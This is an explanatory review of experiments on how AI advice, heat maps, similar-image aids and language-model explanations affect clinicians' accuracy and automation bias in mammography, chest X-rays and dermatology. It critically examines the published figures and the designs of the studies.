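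Human reviewers can also reverse a panel's decision when an AI flag prompts them to look again. In the GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI-prompted review after routine double reading found 11 more cancers, four of which had already been through arbitration.

### What PRAIM can show about screening as a whole

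With AI, radiologists in PRAIM detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same share of women, 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 and made up over half of the additional cancers. Some of these cases would never have become invasive, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

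These rates depend heavily on statistical adjustment, because nobody assigned scans to the two groups at random. Radiologists could see the "normal" tags in the worklist before they chose their software. Some read the tagged scans in Vara MG and then switched to another viewer for the rest, partly because Vara MG at first could not enlarge all four images of a scan together. This left more of the suspicious scans in the comparison group. The researchers learned of this during data collection and changed their analysis plan. They weighted the results to account for which radiologists had read each scan and whether the software had tagged it normal.

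Before this adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the other group. The adjustment changed the difference in recalls from 16% more with AI to 2.5% fewer. The new method passed several checks, including one that simulated a placebo and found almost no effect, as it should. But radiologists may also have chosen their software for reasons that are not in the data. The study also cannot separate the effects of the safety net and the "normal" tags.

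Sweden's randomised MASAI trial of 105,915 women tested a different arrangement, in which the software determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan and also helped them detect cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that AI-supported screening was non-inferior to standard double reading on interval cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, found that recalls rose in some programmes that adopted AI and fell in others. It attributes this to where each programme set the software's threshold and how the programme settled disagreements.

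### Advice shown before the decision

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when radiologists see the advice before they decide. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a rating that they believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

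| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures cannot be read as error rates for real screening. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the system was simulated and began with ten correct suggestions to make it credible. The radiologists also gave no ratings without a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the errors they would have made anyway.

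Later experiments with real software also recorded unaided readings. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten experienced NHS readers assess 60 scans alone and again six weeks later with AI marks on the images. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. On healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 21% without the marks and 39% with them.

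The readers resisted false marks but were misled when a mark was missing. This may be because the marks carried suspicion scores and a low score reassured them. On one healthy scan shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers flagged something when reading alone. Only two did so with the AI, although it marked three areas, with scores of 10% to 35%.

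Eye tracking offers a partial explanation. In 2025, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues found that 12 radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy scans better with AI (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*). With AI, they looked at the cancers for longer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) but at less of the breast (9.5% instead of 11.1%). Looking at less of the breast saves effort when the AI has marked the cancer, but makes an unmarked cancer easier to overlook. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, however, readers fixated 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47 on cancers the AI had missed, which seems too small a change to explain such a large fall in sensitivity.

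The same danger applies to PRAIM's "normal" tags, which radiologists see before they read the scan. Radiologists still sent 8,032 scans tagged normal to a conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. The number of cancers they missed because of a tag is unknown.

### Does it matter which comes first?

Comparing PRAIM with the study by Dratsch and colleagues can't show whether advice is safer after the radiologist has decided, because the two studies differ in too many ways besides timing. Later advice could be safer, since a radiologist who has already made a judgement has something to compare it with. But Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in 30% of the suggestions after the first ten and counted how often radiologists chose the correct rating. PRAIM used real software that displayed alerts on a small number of highly suspicious scans, and a conference reviewed every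 alert that a radiologist accepted. It counted cancers found, and the outcomes of the dismissed alerts are still missing. The radiologist's first judgement in PRAIM was also not fully independent of the AI, because the lack of a "normal" tag showed that the software had not cleared the scan.

Radiologists can also change a decision after a late alert for different reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Some changed a rating because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than their own judgment. The two reasons were about equally common.

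In the most direct comparison in mammography, radiologists adopted wrong AI ratings almost as often when they saw them after making their own judgement as when they saw them first. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 scans with AI ratings, and secretly shifted 30% of the ratings by one category. When the wrong rating came first, radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When it came after their own judgement, they switched to it in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

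According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the second figure counts only cases where radiologists changed a correct first judgement. The first figure may include mistakes they would have made without advice, so the harm from seeing the AI first could be even smaller than it looks. The experiment had six readers at one hospital, and half of the scans showed cancer, so it cannot rule out a modest benefit from either order.

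To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to randomize the order and keep everything else the same, as one trial has done with doctors using a language model. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports that Gommers's team is running further experiments on whether AI information should appear as soon as a radiologist opens a case or only on request.

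## Chest X-rays: heat maps and similar images as a check on a faulty model

A model can learn to recognise pneumonia from something other than the lungs. If the pneumonia patients in its training data were mostly old, signs of ageing in the bones will predict the disease fairly well, and the model may rely on them, which researchers call a shortcut. The diagnosis alone doesn't reveal the shortcut, because the model will often be right. Developers supply heat maps partly so that doctors can catch such faults, and several experiments with chest X-rays have tested whether doctors do.

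### How a heat map is made

Grad-CAM, a common method, works on the layered networks that many image classifiers use:

1. The network scans the X-ray for many visual patterns. It records how strongly each pattern appears in each cell of a coarse grid laid over the image.
2. From these grids, it computes a score for each diagnosis.
3. To explain the pneumonia score, the software calculates how much the score would rise if a pattern appeared slightly more strongly. The average over the whole grid is that pattern's weight.
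4. In each cell, the software multiplies the strength of every pattern by its weight and adds up the results. It sets negative totals to zero.
5. It enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it, usually with the warmest colours for the highest totals.

If *a*ₖ is the strength of pattern *k* in a cell and *w*ₖ is its weight, the heat in that cell is:

heat = max(0, Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ)

Suppose a network used only three patterns, with weights of 0.6 for cloudy patches, 0.1 for rib edges and −0.4 for clear lung. A cell where these patterns have strengths of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 gets 0.54 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.52, so it lights up. A cell of mostly clear lung, with strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, gets −0.28 and stays blank. Real networks use hundreds of patterns, most of which have no simple name.

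Other methods produce similar images. LIME hides patches of the image and measures how the score changes. SmoothGrad calculates how much each pixel affects the score, and averages the result over several copies of the image with random noise added.

As *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* explains, the position of the colour on a heat map shows which area of the X-ray the model used, and its strength shows how much that area contributed. The user can judge whether the area was appropriate. But the map doesn't show what the model found there, or whether the finding justifies the diagnosis. For example, pneumonia and heart failure can both cloud the lower part of a lung. If a model mistakes heart failure for pneumonia because of that cloudiness, its heat map may look like the map for a correct diagnosis.

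### A pneumonia model that measured age

The US Food and Drug Administration had urged developers to make their models' logic transparent so that clinicians could review it. In a 2023 paper in JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether this review catches a faulty model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed vignettes (written cases) based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot keep up with the body's needs. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Clinicians judged separately whether the patient had each of three conditions: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways).

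According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw two vignettes without AI, then six with AI predictions, and finally one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

MedPath's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the planted faults. Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model, and the other three used a model with one of these biases:

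- It rated pneumonia as highly likely in every patient aged 80 or over.
- It rated heart failure as highly likely in every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- It rated COPD as highly likely whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

Each clinician met only one of the biases. The predictions for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model.

To create the biased pneumonia model, the researchers trained a model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. On one patient's X-ray, its heat map highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and spine, where low bone density is a sign of age. Pneumonia is a lung infection, but the map highlighted nothing relevant in the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it. The standard model's heat map for a patient who did have pneumonia highlighted part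 of the left lung.

Without AI, clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy with each kind of advice:

| Model | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (up 2.9 points) | 77.4% (up 4.4 points) |
| Biased | 61.7% (down 11.3 points) | 63.9% (down 9.1 points) |

With the biased model, heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy that clinicians had lost, and this difference was not statistically significant. Most of the loss came from lower specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly cleared of it, as one would expect from models that found disease too readily. Accuracy on the affected diagnosis may have fallen by more than 11.3 points, because the registration defines accuracy across all three diagnoses and the bias affected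 only one.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faults to be obvious and was surprised that clinicians missed them. Two thirds of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased against certain groups of patients. They may have assumed that the software had found a sign of pneumonia that they could not see. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers suggested that clinicians might need training with heat maps, or that text might explain a model better than images.

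Fok and Weld's argument implies that even a perfect warning could only be expected to bring accuracy back to around 73%, because a clinician who noticed the fault would still have had to make the diagnosis alone.

The experiment was run as an online survey. The clinicians were younger than average, and they treat patients rather than specialise in reading X-rays. Radiologists might have understood the maps better. The clinicians also did not diagnose the AI-assisted vignettes on their own before seeing the model's advice, so it is impossible to tell from their answers how many correct judgements the biased model overturned.

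*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point loss in arguing that developers should give users ways to verify answers, not explanations of them. The experiment supports only part of that argument, because it found that heat maps were a poor safeguard but did not test any way of verifying answers. It also did not find that heat maps made the harm worse, since clinicians who saw the biased model without them had a slightly larger loss.

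### Marks for radiologists and for other doctors

Doctors often follow wrong advice about chest X-rays even when it comes without any marks on the image. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with written findings and a diagnosis, which were wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others that it came from a radiologist.

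Among radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and another 28% were right both times. Among the other doctors, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. Some of these mistakes would have happened without any advice, but nobody diagnosed the cases alone, so the number is unknown. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but the supposed source made no significant difference to their accuracy.

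In a second experiment, the researchers added arrows pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*). They tested 117 internal and emergency medicine doctors and 106 radiologists, and this time all the advice was right. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the internal and emergency doctors. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. They were already right in most cases and had little room to improve, although the arrows seemed to help them more with the hardest X-ray.

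All the advice in the study was right, so a diagnosis counted as correct whenever the doctor agreed with the advice. Arrows would raise that score if they helped doctors find the abnormality, but also if they only made the advice more convincing. The result therefore does not show that arrows help doctors check advice. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of explained advice when it is wrong needs further research.

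### A box on the image or a similar case

Later research included wrong advice and compared two visual aids. Each of 220 American doctors, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays in 2022. After opening each image, they saw a diagnosis supposedly produced by an AI. The diagnosis was wrong for two of the eight X-rays. One group saw a box around the region that supported the diagnosis. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, which they could compare with the patient's.

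When the advice was right, doctors who saw boxes gave the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of cases, compared with 85.3% for those who saw a similar case. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither aid was consistently better at helping doctors catch a mistake. On a normal X-ray that the supposed AI labeled as pneumonia, 6 of 28 doctors with a box and 11 of 28 with a similar case gave the right answer. On a broken rib that it labeled as a lung nodule, 6 of 27 with a box and 2 of 31 with a similar case were right.

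A typical case of the suggested disease may not help the doctor much because it doesn't show other diseases that could look similar.

Doctors also agreed with both right and wrong advice more quickly when they saw boxes. The researchers interpret this as trust without verification. Speed alone is weak evidence for that, since looking at a marked region takes less time than comparing two X-rays. But when the advice was wrong, any checking the boxes encouraged clearly did little good. Every doctor saw one aid or the other, so we can't tell whether either was better than none.

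The advice also came with a confidence score, which the researchers chose at random between 65% and 94%. Higher scores came with more precise boxes or more typical examples. When the advice was right, doctors who were not radiologists did better with boxes than with a similar case only if the score was high, whereas radiologists did so only if it was low. This may be because less experienced readers found a precise box with a high score especially persuasive, while radiologists were especially sceptical of an unconvincing example with a low score.

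Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, compared AI advice with and without boxes. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan for possible lung cancer. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three they saw results presented as AI output, which the researchers had made wrong for 12 patients. The researchers analyzed data from five radiologists after excluding a sixth who had partly guessed the purpose of the experiment.

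| | No AI | Wrong result, no box | Wrong result, session with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cancers labelled "normal": missed | 2.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| Eight cancer-free X-rays labelled "abnormal": sent for CT | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

When the supposed AI raised a false alarm, a radiologist could check its advice by looking at the boxed region and finding no tumour. The improvement on these X-rays was small and could be due to chance. The improvement was significant for missed cancers, but those X-rays had no box because the supposed AI had labelled them normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other images saved radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the unmarked ones. However, the session with boxes always came last, and the figures for missed cancers rest on just 20 readings per session.

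### Comparing the patient with labelled images

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, designed an aid called 2-factor retrieval to help users verify a diagnosis. The software gives a diagnosis and displays four X-rays that other physicians have confirmed as examples of it, which the user compares with the patient's X-ray. The method depends on the software retrieving suitable images and the user recognising the same disease in the patient.

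For the test, 69 physicians, including 25 radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays, choosing from 14 possible diagnoses. Each read three with 2-factor retrieval, three with an AI diagnosis and an optional heat map, three with an AI diagnosis alone and three without AI. The model was right about two thirds of the images.

| What the physician saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
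|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and four labelled images | 69% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and optional heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% |

The model's diagnosis clearly helped when it was right. The differences between the aids were much smaller than the margins of error, which were about ±12 percentage points when the advice was right and ±15 when it was wrong.

The paper says 2-factor retrieval had the highest overall accuracy, at 70%, but that figure applies to cases where the model was right. If two thirds of the advice is right, the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of about 55% with labelled images, 52% with either a heat map or a bare diagnosis, and 38% without AI. The model was right in 67% of cases, so accepting its diagnosis every time would have been more accurate than any of these.

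Solomon and colleagues infer that physicians fall back on their own expertise when the model is wrong, because physicians' accuracy in those cases was about the same with and without AI. But physicians without AI correctly diagnosed only 24% of those images, which were probably harder, so there were few correct diagnoses that wrong advice could change. Accuracy may also have stayed about the same because some physicians gave up a correct diagnosis while others corrected a wrong one. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the physicians gave only one answer per image.

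Labelled images seem to have helped some users when the advice was right. In those cases, radiologists diagnosed 65% correctly with labelled images, 60% with a bare diagnosis and 50% with a heat map. Among the other physicians, labelled images and heat maps performed about equally well. When physicians had low confidence in their answers, they were right about 30% of the time with labelled images, 15% with a bare diagnosis and 10% with a heat map. These subgroups are small, though. The 25 radiologists saw three images each, which gave only about 50 readings per aid in which the model was right. When the model was wrong, no aid noticeably helped either the radiologists or the other physicians.

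### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Jabbour and colleagues finished collecting data in January 2023, and the other chest X-ray experiments described above also predate 2025. More recent work adds evidence but does not repeat the test with a deliberately biased model.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (about 16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times, first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with a SmoothGrad heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the answer and to 88.5% with the heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant, even though the surgeons had also had another look at each scan. This agrees with Jabbour's results for the standard model, where most of the benefit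 came from the prediction itself.

Another 2026 study, *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, recorded where people looked as they decided whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI recommendations were right for 18 images and wrong for 6. The study found that explanations users could verify against the image encouraged them to check the visual evidence, though looking at the right place does not guarantee the right diagnosis. Every participant received wrong recommendations for the same six images, so the effect of a wrong recommendation is hard to separate from the difficulty of those images.

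Replacing images with text, as Jabbour and colleagues suggested, may not solve the problem either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who were initially wrong adopted correct advice from a language model 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. Physicians who were initially right resisted wrong advice 92% of the time without a citation, but only 35% of the time with one.

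## Written explanations from language models: two trials with different results

A large language model can name the findings on a scan and explain in writing how they are supposed to lead to a diagnosis, which a heat map can't do. The doctor can then compare each statement with the scan and the patient's record. In one randomised trial, such explanations made radiologists more accurate. In another, primary care physicians gained less from them than from the diagnosis alone, though that difference could be due to chance.

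### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. The cases came from the Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles in the New England Journal of Medicine. Each had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in one of three formats:

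- a bare answer, from a prompt that asked only for a diagnosis (24 radiologists)
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, with a short comment on each (30 radiologists)
- a step-by-step explanation, which the paper calls a chain-of-thought explanation, from a prompt that asked GPT-4 to diagnose the patient and explain the diagnosis step by step (23 radiologists)

In one case, a 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in the liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye. The step-by-step explanation named a melanoma that had spread from the eye, then went through the blindness, the mass and the other tumours in turn. The list put a different type of cancer first and omitted melanoma.

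| | Bare answer | List of five | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| GPT-4's diagnosis right | 75% | 65% (80% counting the whole list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no advice, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81.2–90.1% | 75.0–87.7% | 90.8–94.0% |
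| Overrode a wrong diagnosis | 69.4–75.0% | 20.0–36.7% | 69.6% |

The last two rows contain ranges because Spitzer and colleagues reported separate rates for advice with correct and incorrect explanations. For the list of diagnoses, following the advice means giving the first one.

Radiologists given step-by-step explanations were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those given bare answers (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning helped them recognise and correct GPT-4's errors. The override rates do not support this, because radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often with a bare answer as with a step-by-step explanation. The rate for step-by-step explanations comes from only four cases.

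The radiologists also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation contained an error (94.0%) than when it did not (90.8%). If they had been checking the reasoning, one would expect the opposite. They may have confirmed some diagnoses from the scan and ignored the faulty step, but in those cases they relied on the scan rather than the explanation.

The list did worst, which fits poorly with Fok and Weld's conjecture that a user needs to see how the alternatives compare. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage radiologists from thinking of a sixth. But the list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right one was second, so radiologists often failed to choose the right diagnosis even when it was listed. The comparison with the other formats is also uneven, because GPT-4 made different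 mistakes in each, and the wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists may have been harder to spot.

### Better advice or a better explanation?

The radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations also received more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when the prompt asked for steps and in 15 when it did not. That difference of 5 percentage points could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage.

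Radiologists were correct about 90% of the time when the advice was right. When it was wrong, they followed it about 30% of the time, so they were correct in at most about 70% of those cases. Replacing wrong advice with right advice in one case out of 20 would therefore raise their accuracy by at least 0.05 × (0.90 − 0.70), or 1 percentage point. If they were never correct when the advice was wrong, the gain would be 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5 points.

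Spitzer and colleagues tried several ways to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. The advantage of step-by-step explanations over the bare answer remained significant in a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. It shrank to about 2.5 points in another model, which adjusted for the time radiologists took, the length of the advice and the length of their answers. That adjustment may remove too much, since a step-by-step explanation is bound to be longer and take more time to read. If it helps people by making them spend longer on the case, that is still a benefit of the explanation.

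The closest thing to a fair comparison uses only the cases where all three formats were correct, or all three were incorrect, in both diagnosis and explanation. The published percentages are consistent with eight such cases. Radiologists were right in 89.6% of their assessments with the answer alone, 94.0% with a step-by-step explanation and 95.8% with a list. Step-by-step explanations had no significant advantage here. But Spitzer and colleagues point out that this analysis drops the cases in which the advice made the most difference, and with accuracy near 90% there was little room for improvement.

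The trial mostly compared a short explanation with a long one, because GPT-4's "bare" answers often included a sentence or two that repeated the findings. For the woman with melanoma, the bare answer mentioned the mass, the blindness and the spread to other organs.

The results may also reflect chance differences between the groups, because each had only 23 to 30 radiologists and those with AI never diagnosed the cases alone. Schemmer's two ratios can't be calculated without those initial judgements. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so even those given step-by-step explanations would have done better, on average, by accepting all its suggestions.

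### Skin diagnoses by physicians and the public

In the second trial, one model made the diagnoses and another wrote the explanations. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin diseases (*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a 2025 preprint published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026). Each physician assessed 12 photographs without a medical history and could name up to three possible diagnoses for each. An image classifier gave predictions that were right about 79% of the time. A separate group of 623 lay people had the easier task of deciding whether a spot was a melanoma or a harmless mole, and the predictions they saw were right for 10 of 12 images.

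The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four aids: the prediction and a confidence score alone, a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or text written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. They also randomised whether participants recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the advice.

Without AI, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first for 11.5% of photographs. AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points overall. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points when an LLM's explanation was added, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which reports the published figures.

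The 8.1-point difference was not significant. In the preprint, its confidence interval ran from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of LLM text. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, the interval for the advantage of step-by-step explanations was 0.3 to 14.2 points. These intervals overlap, so the two trials contradict each other less than their main results suggest. The tasks also differed, because the radiologists could compare the explanation with a description of the patient, while the physicians had only a photograph.

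The results for lay people were much clearer:

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Prediction and LLM text | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Aids that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, which would be expected if they mainly made people more willing to follow the prediction. LLM text still did well on average because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the prediction alone, LLM text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted another 6.5 when it was wrong. At those rates, its average benefit over the prediction alone would disappear if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

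Lay people struggled to judge the quality of the text. Three dermatologists rated how accurate and informative each explanation was. When the prediction was right, poorly rated LLM text still improved lay people's accuracy more than poorly rated heat maps or similar images did. Xu and colleagues describe one harmless but irregular mole that the AI called a melanoma. The text correctly described the mole's two halves as not matching, a recognised warning sign of melanoma that harmless moles can also have. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

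### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

Physicians' accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians "caught AI errors". *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, calls expertise a firewall.

But wrong advice could overturn very few correct diagnoses by the physicians, because they made so few. Each saw about 2.5 wrong predictions. If those photographs were as hard as the rest, the 153 physicians together would have diagnosed about 44 of them correctly without AI, given their unaided accuracy of 11.5% (153 × 2.5 × 0.115). Only about half gave an unaided diagnosis first, so wrong advice could visibly have overturned roughly 22 correct judgements. Lay people started at about 70% accuracy, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much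 more.

Accuracy also stays the same when a physician abandons one wrong diagnosis for another that the AI suggested, because both score zero. To detect these switches, the researchers would have to count how often physicians changed their answer to match a wrong prediction.

The physicians were also reluctant to accept correct advice. With AI, they put the correct diagnosis first for about 33% of photographs, although the AI was right about 79% of the time. They included the correct diagnosis among their three answers about 60% of the time, so they often listed it but ranked another diagnosis first. Their scepticism may have protected them from some of the AI's errors, but it also led them to miss many correct diagnoses.

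Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same photographs as the physicians, to compare people with different levels of training. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. A larger share of the students were also "deferential", which the paper defines as getting an answer right only when the AI was right.

This definition does not distinguish deference from lack of skill. A physician who ignores the AI completely and is right about 11.5% of the time has about a 74% chance (0.885^2.5) of answering incorrectly on every photograph where the AI's prediction is wrong. Most such physicians would count as deferential if they got anything right, even though they never followed the AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the advice, because people who often make mistakes will meet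 the definition more easily, whatever they think of the AI.

LLM text may also have helped physicians judge how likely they were to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with LLM text and 0.08 without AI. The benefit persisted when the AI was wrong, whereas lay people's confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy when LLM text supported a wrong prediction. A physician who doubts a diagnosis can order a test or refer the patient to a dermatologist. The trial offered neither option, so it is unclear whether judging their accuracy better would have led physicians to provide better care.

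### Seeing the AI's answer first

In the human-first order, participants recorded a diagnosis, then saw the advice and gave a final answer. In the AI-first order, they saw the photograph and the advice together and gave a diagnosis, then reconsidered it with the advice hidden. Everyone made two decisions per image, so neither group had the advantage of an extra look.

Overall final accuracy was about the same in both orders. Among physicians, it differed by 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 9.1 points in one direction to 5.0 in the other. But Xu and colleagues report that people did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its prediction first. With LLM text, the share of physicians who deferred fully to the AI was 19 points higher in the AI-first order, the largest increase for any aid.

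The 19-point increase is weaker evidence than it sounds because it represents only three or four people. Four aids and two orders make eight groups, with about 19 physicians in each. Under the definition of deference used, a few unlucky guesses could also have put those people in the deferential group. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points, which was not significant.

According to Zewe, the researchers suggest that systems should make users commit to a diagnosis before showing them the AI's. This seems a sensible precaution, since it did not measurably reduce overall accuracy in this trial, but it may not suit every setting. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. In the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists adopted wrong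 ratings about equally often whether they saw the AI's rating before or after making their own.

### Medical students who recorded their beliefs

*AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports an experiment with 257 medical students in China that gives a better view of how explanations change people's minds. Each student read 15 cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses. The student then saw advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and could revise the division. Only some students saw clinical reasons with the advice. Students were paid more for putting a high probability on the correct diagnosis, under a rule that made it best to report their real beliefs.

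According to the paper's abstract, explanations raised the probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right, and lowered it by 4.6 when the advice was wrong. Its main table gives slightly larger effects, 6.3 and 4.9. The results are more informative when divided by the student's first judgement:

| Student's first diagnosis | AI's advice | Probability on the correct diagnosis, without explanation | With explanation |
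|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations made little difference when the student and the AI were both right or both wrong. They added 13.8 points when only the AI was right and took away 14.4 when only the student was right. These two results closely resemble Schemmer's two ratios, though they are based on probabilities instead of final answers. A gain in the first case and a loss in the second is what happens when an explanation persuades people without helping them check the AI's answer.

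Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate students seemed to think the AI was. Let *p* be the probability a student gives to a diagnosis before the AI recommends it, and μ the AI's accuracy. If the AI's errors fall evenly on the other four diagnoses, Bayes' rule gives the probability the student should hold afterwards:

new probability = *p*μ / (*p*μ + (1 − *p*)(1 − μ)/4)

GPT-4o was right in about 73% of cases. A student who had given its diagnosis a 10% chance should raise that to 0.073 / (0.073 + 0.061), or about 55%. Raising it to 77% would mean treating the AI as right 88% of the time.

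By this measure, the students trusted the AI too much even without explanations. They acted as though its accuracy were 83.9% when the advice was right and 75.8% when it was wrong. With explanations, these figures rose to 88.2% and 79.2%. The students could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, since they trusted right advice more in both conditions. But the explanations increased trust by similar amounts in both cases, so they improved this ability little, if at all.

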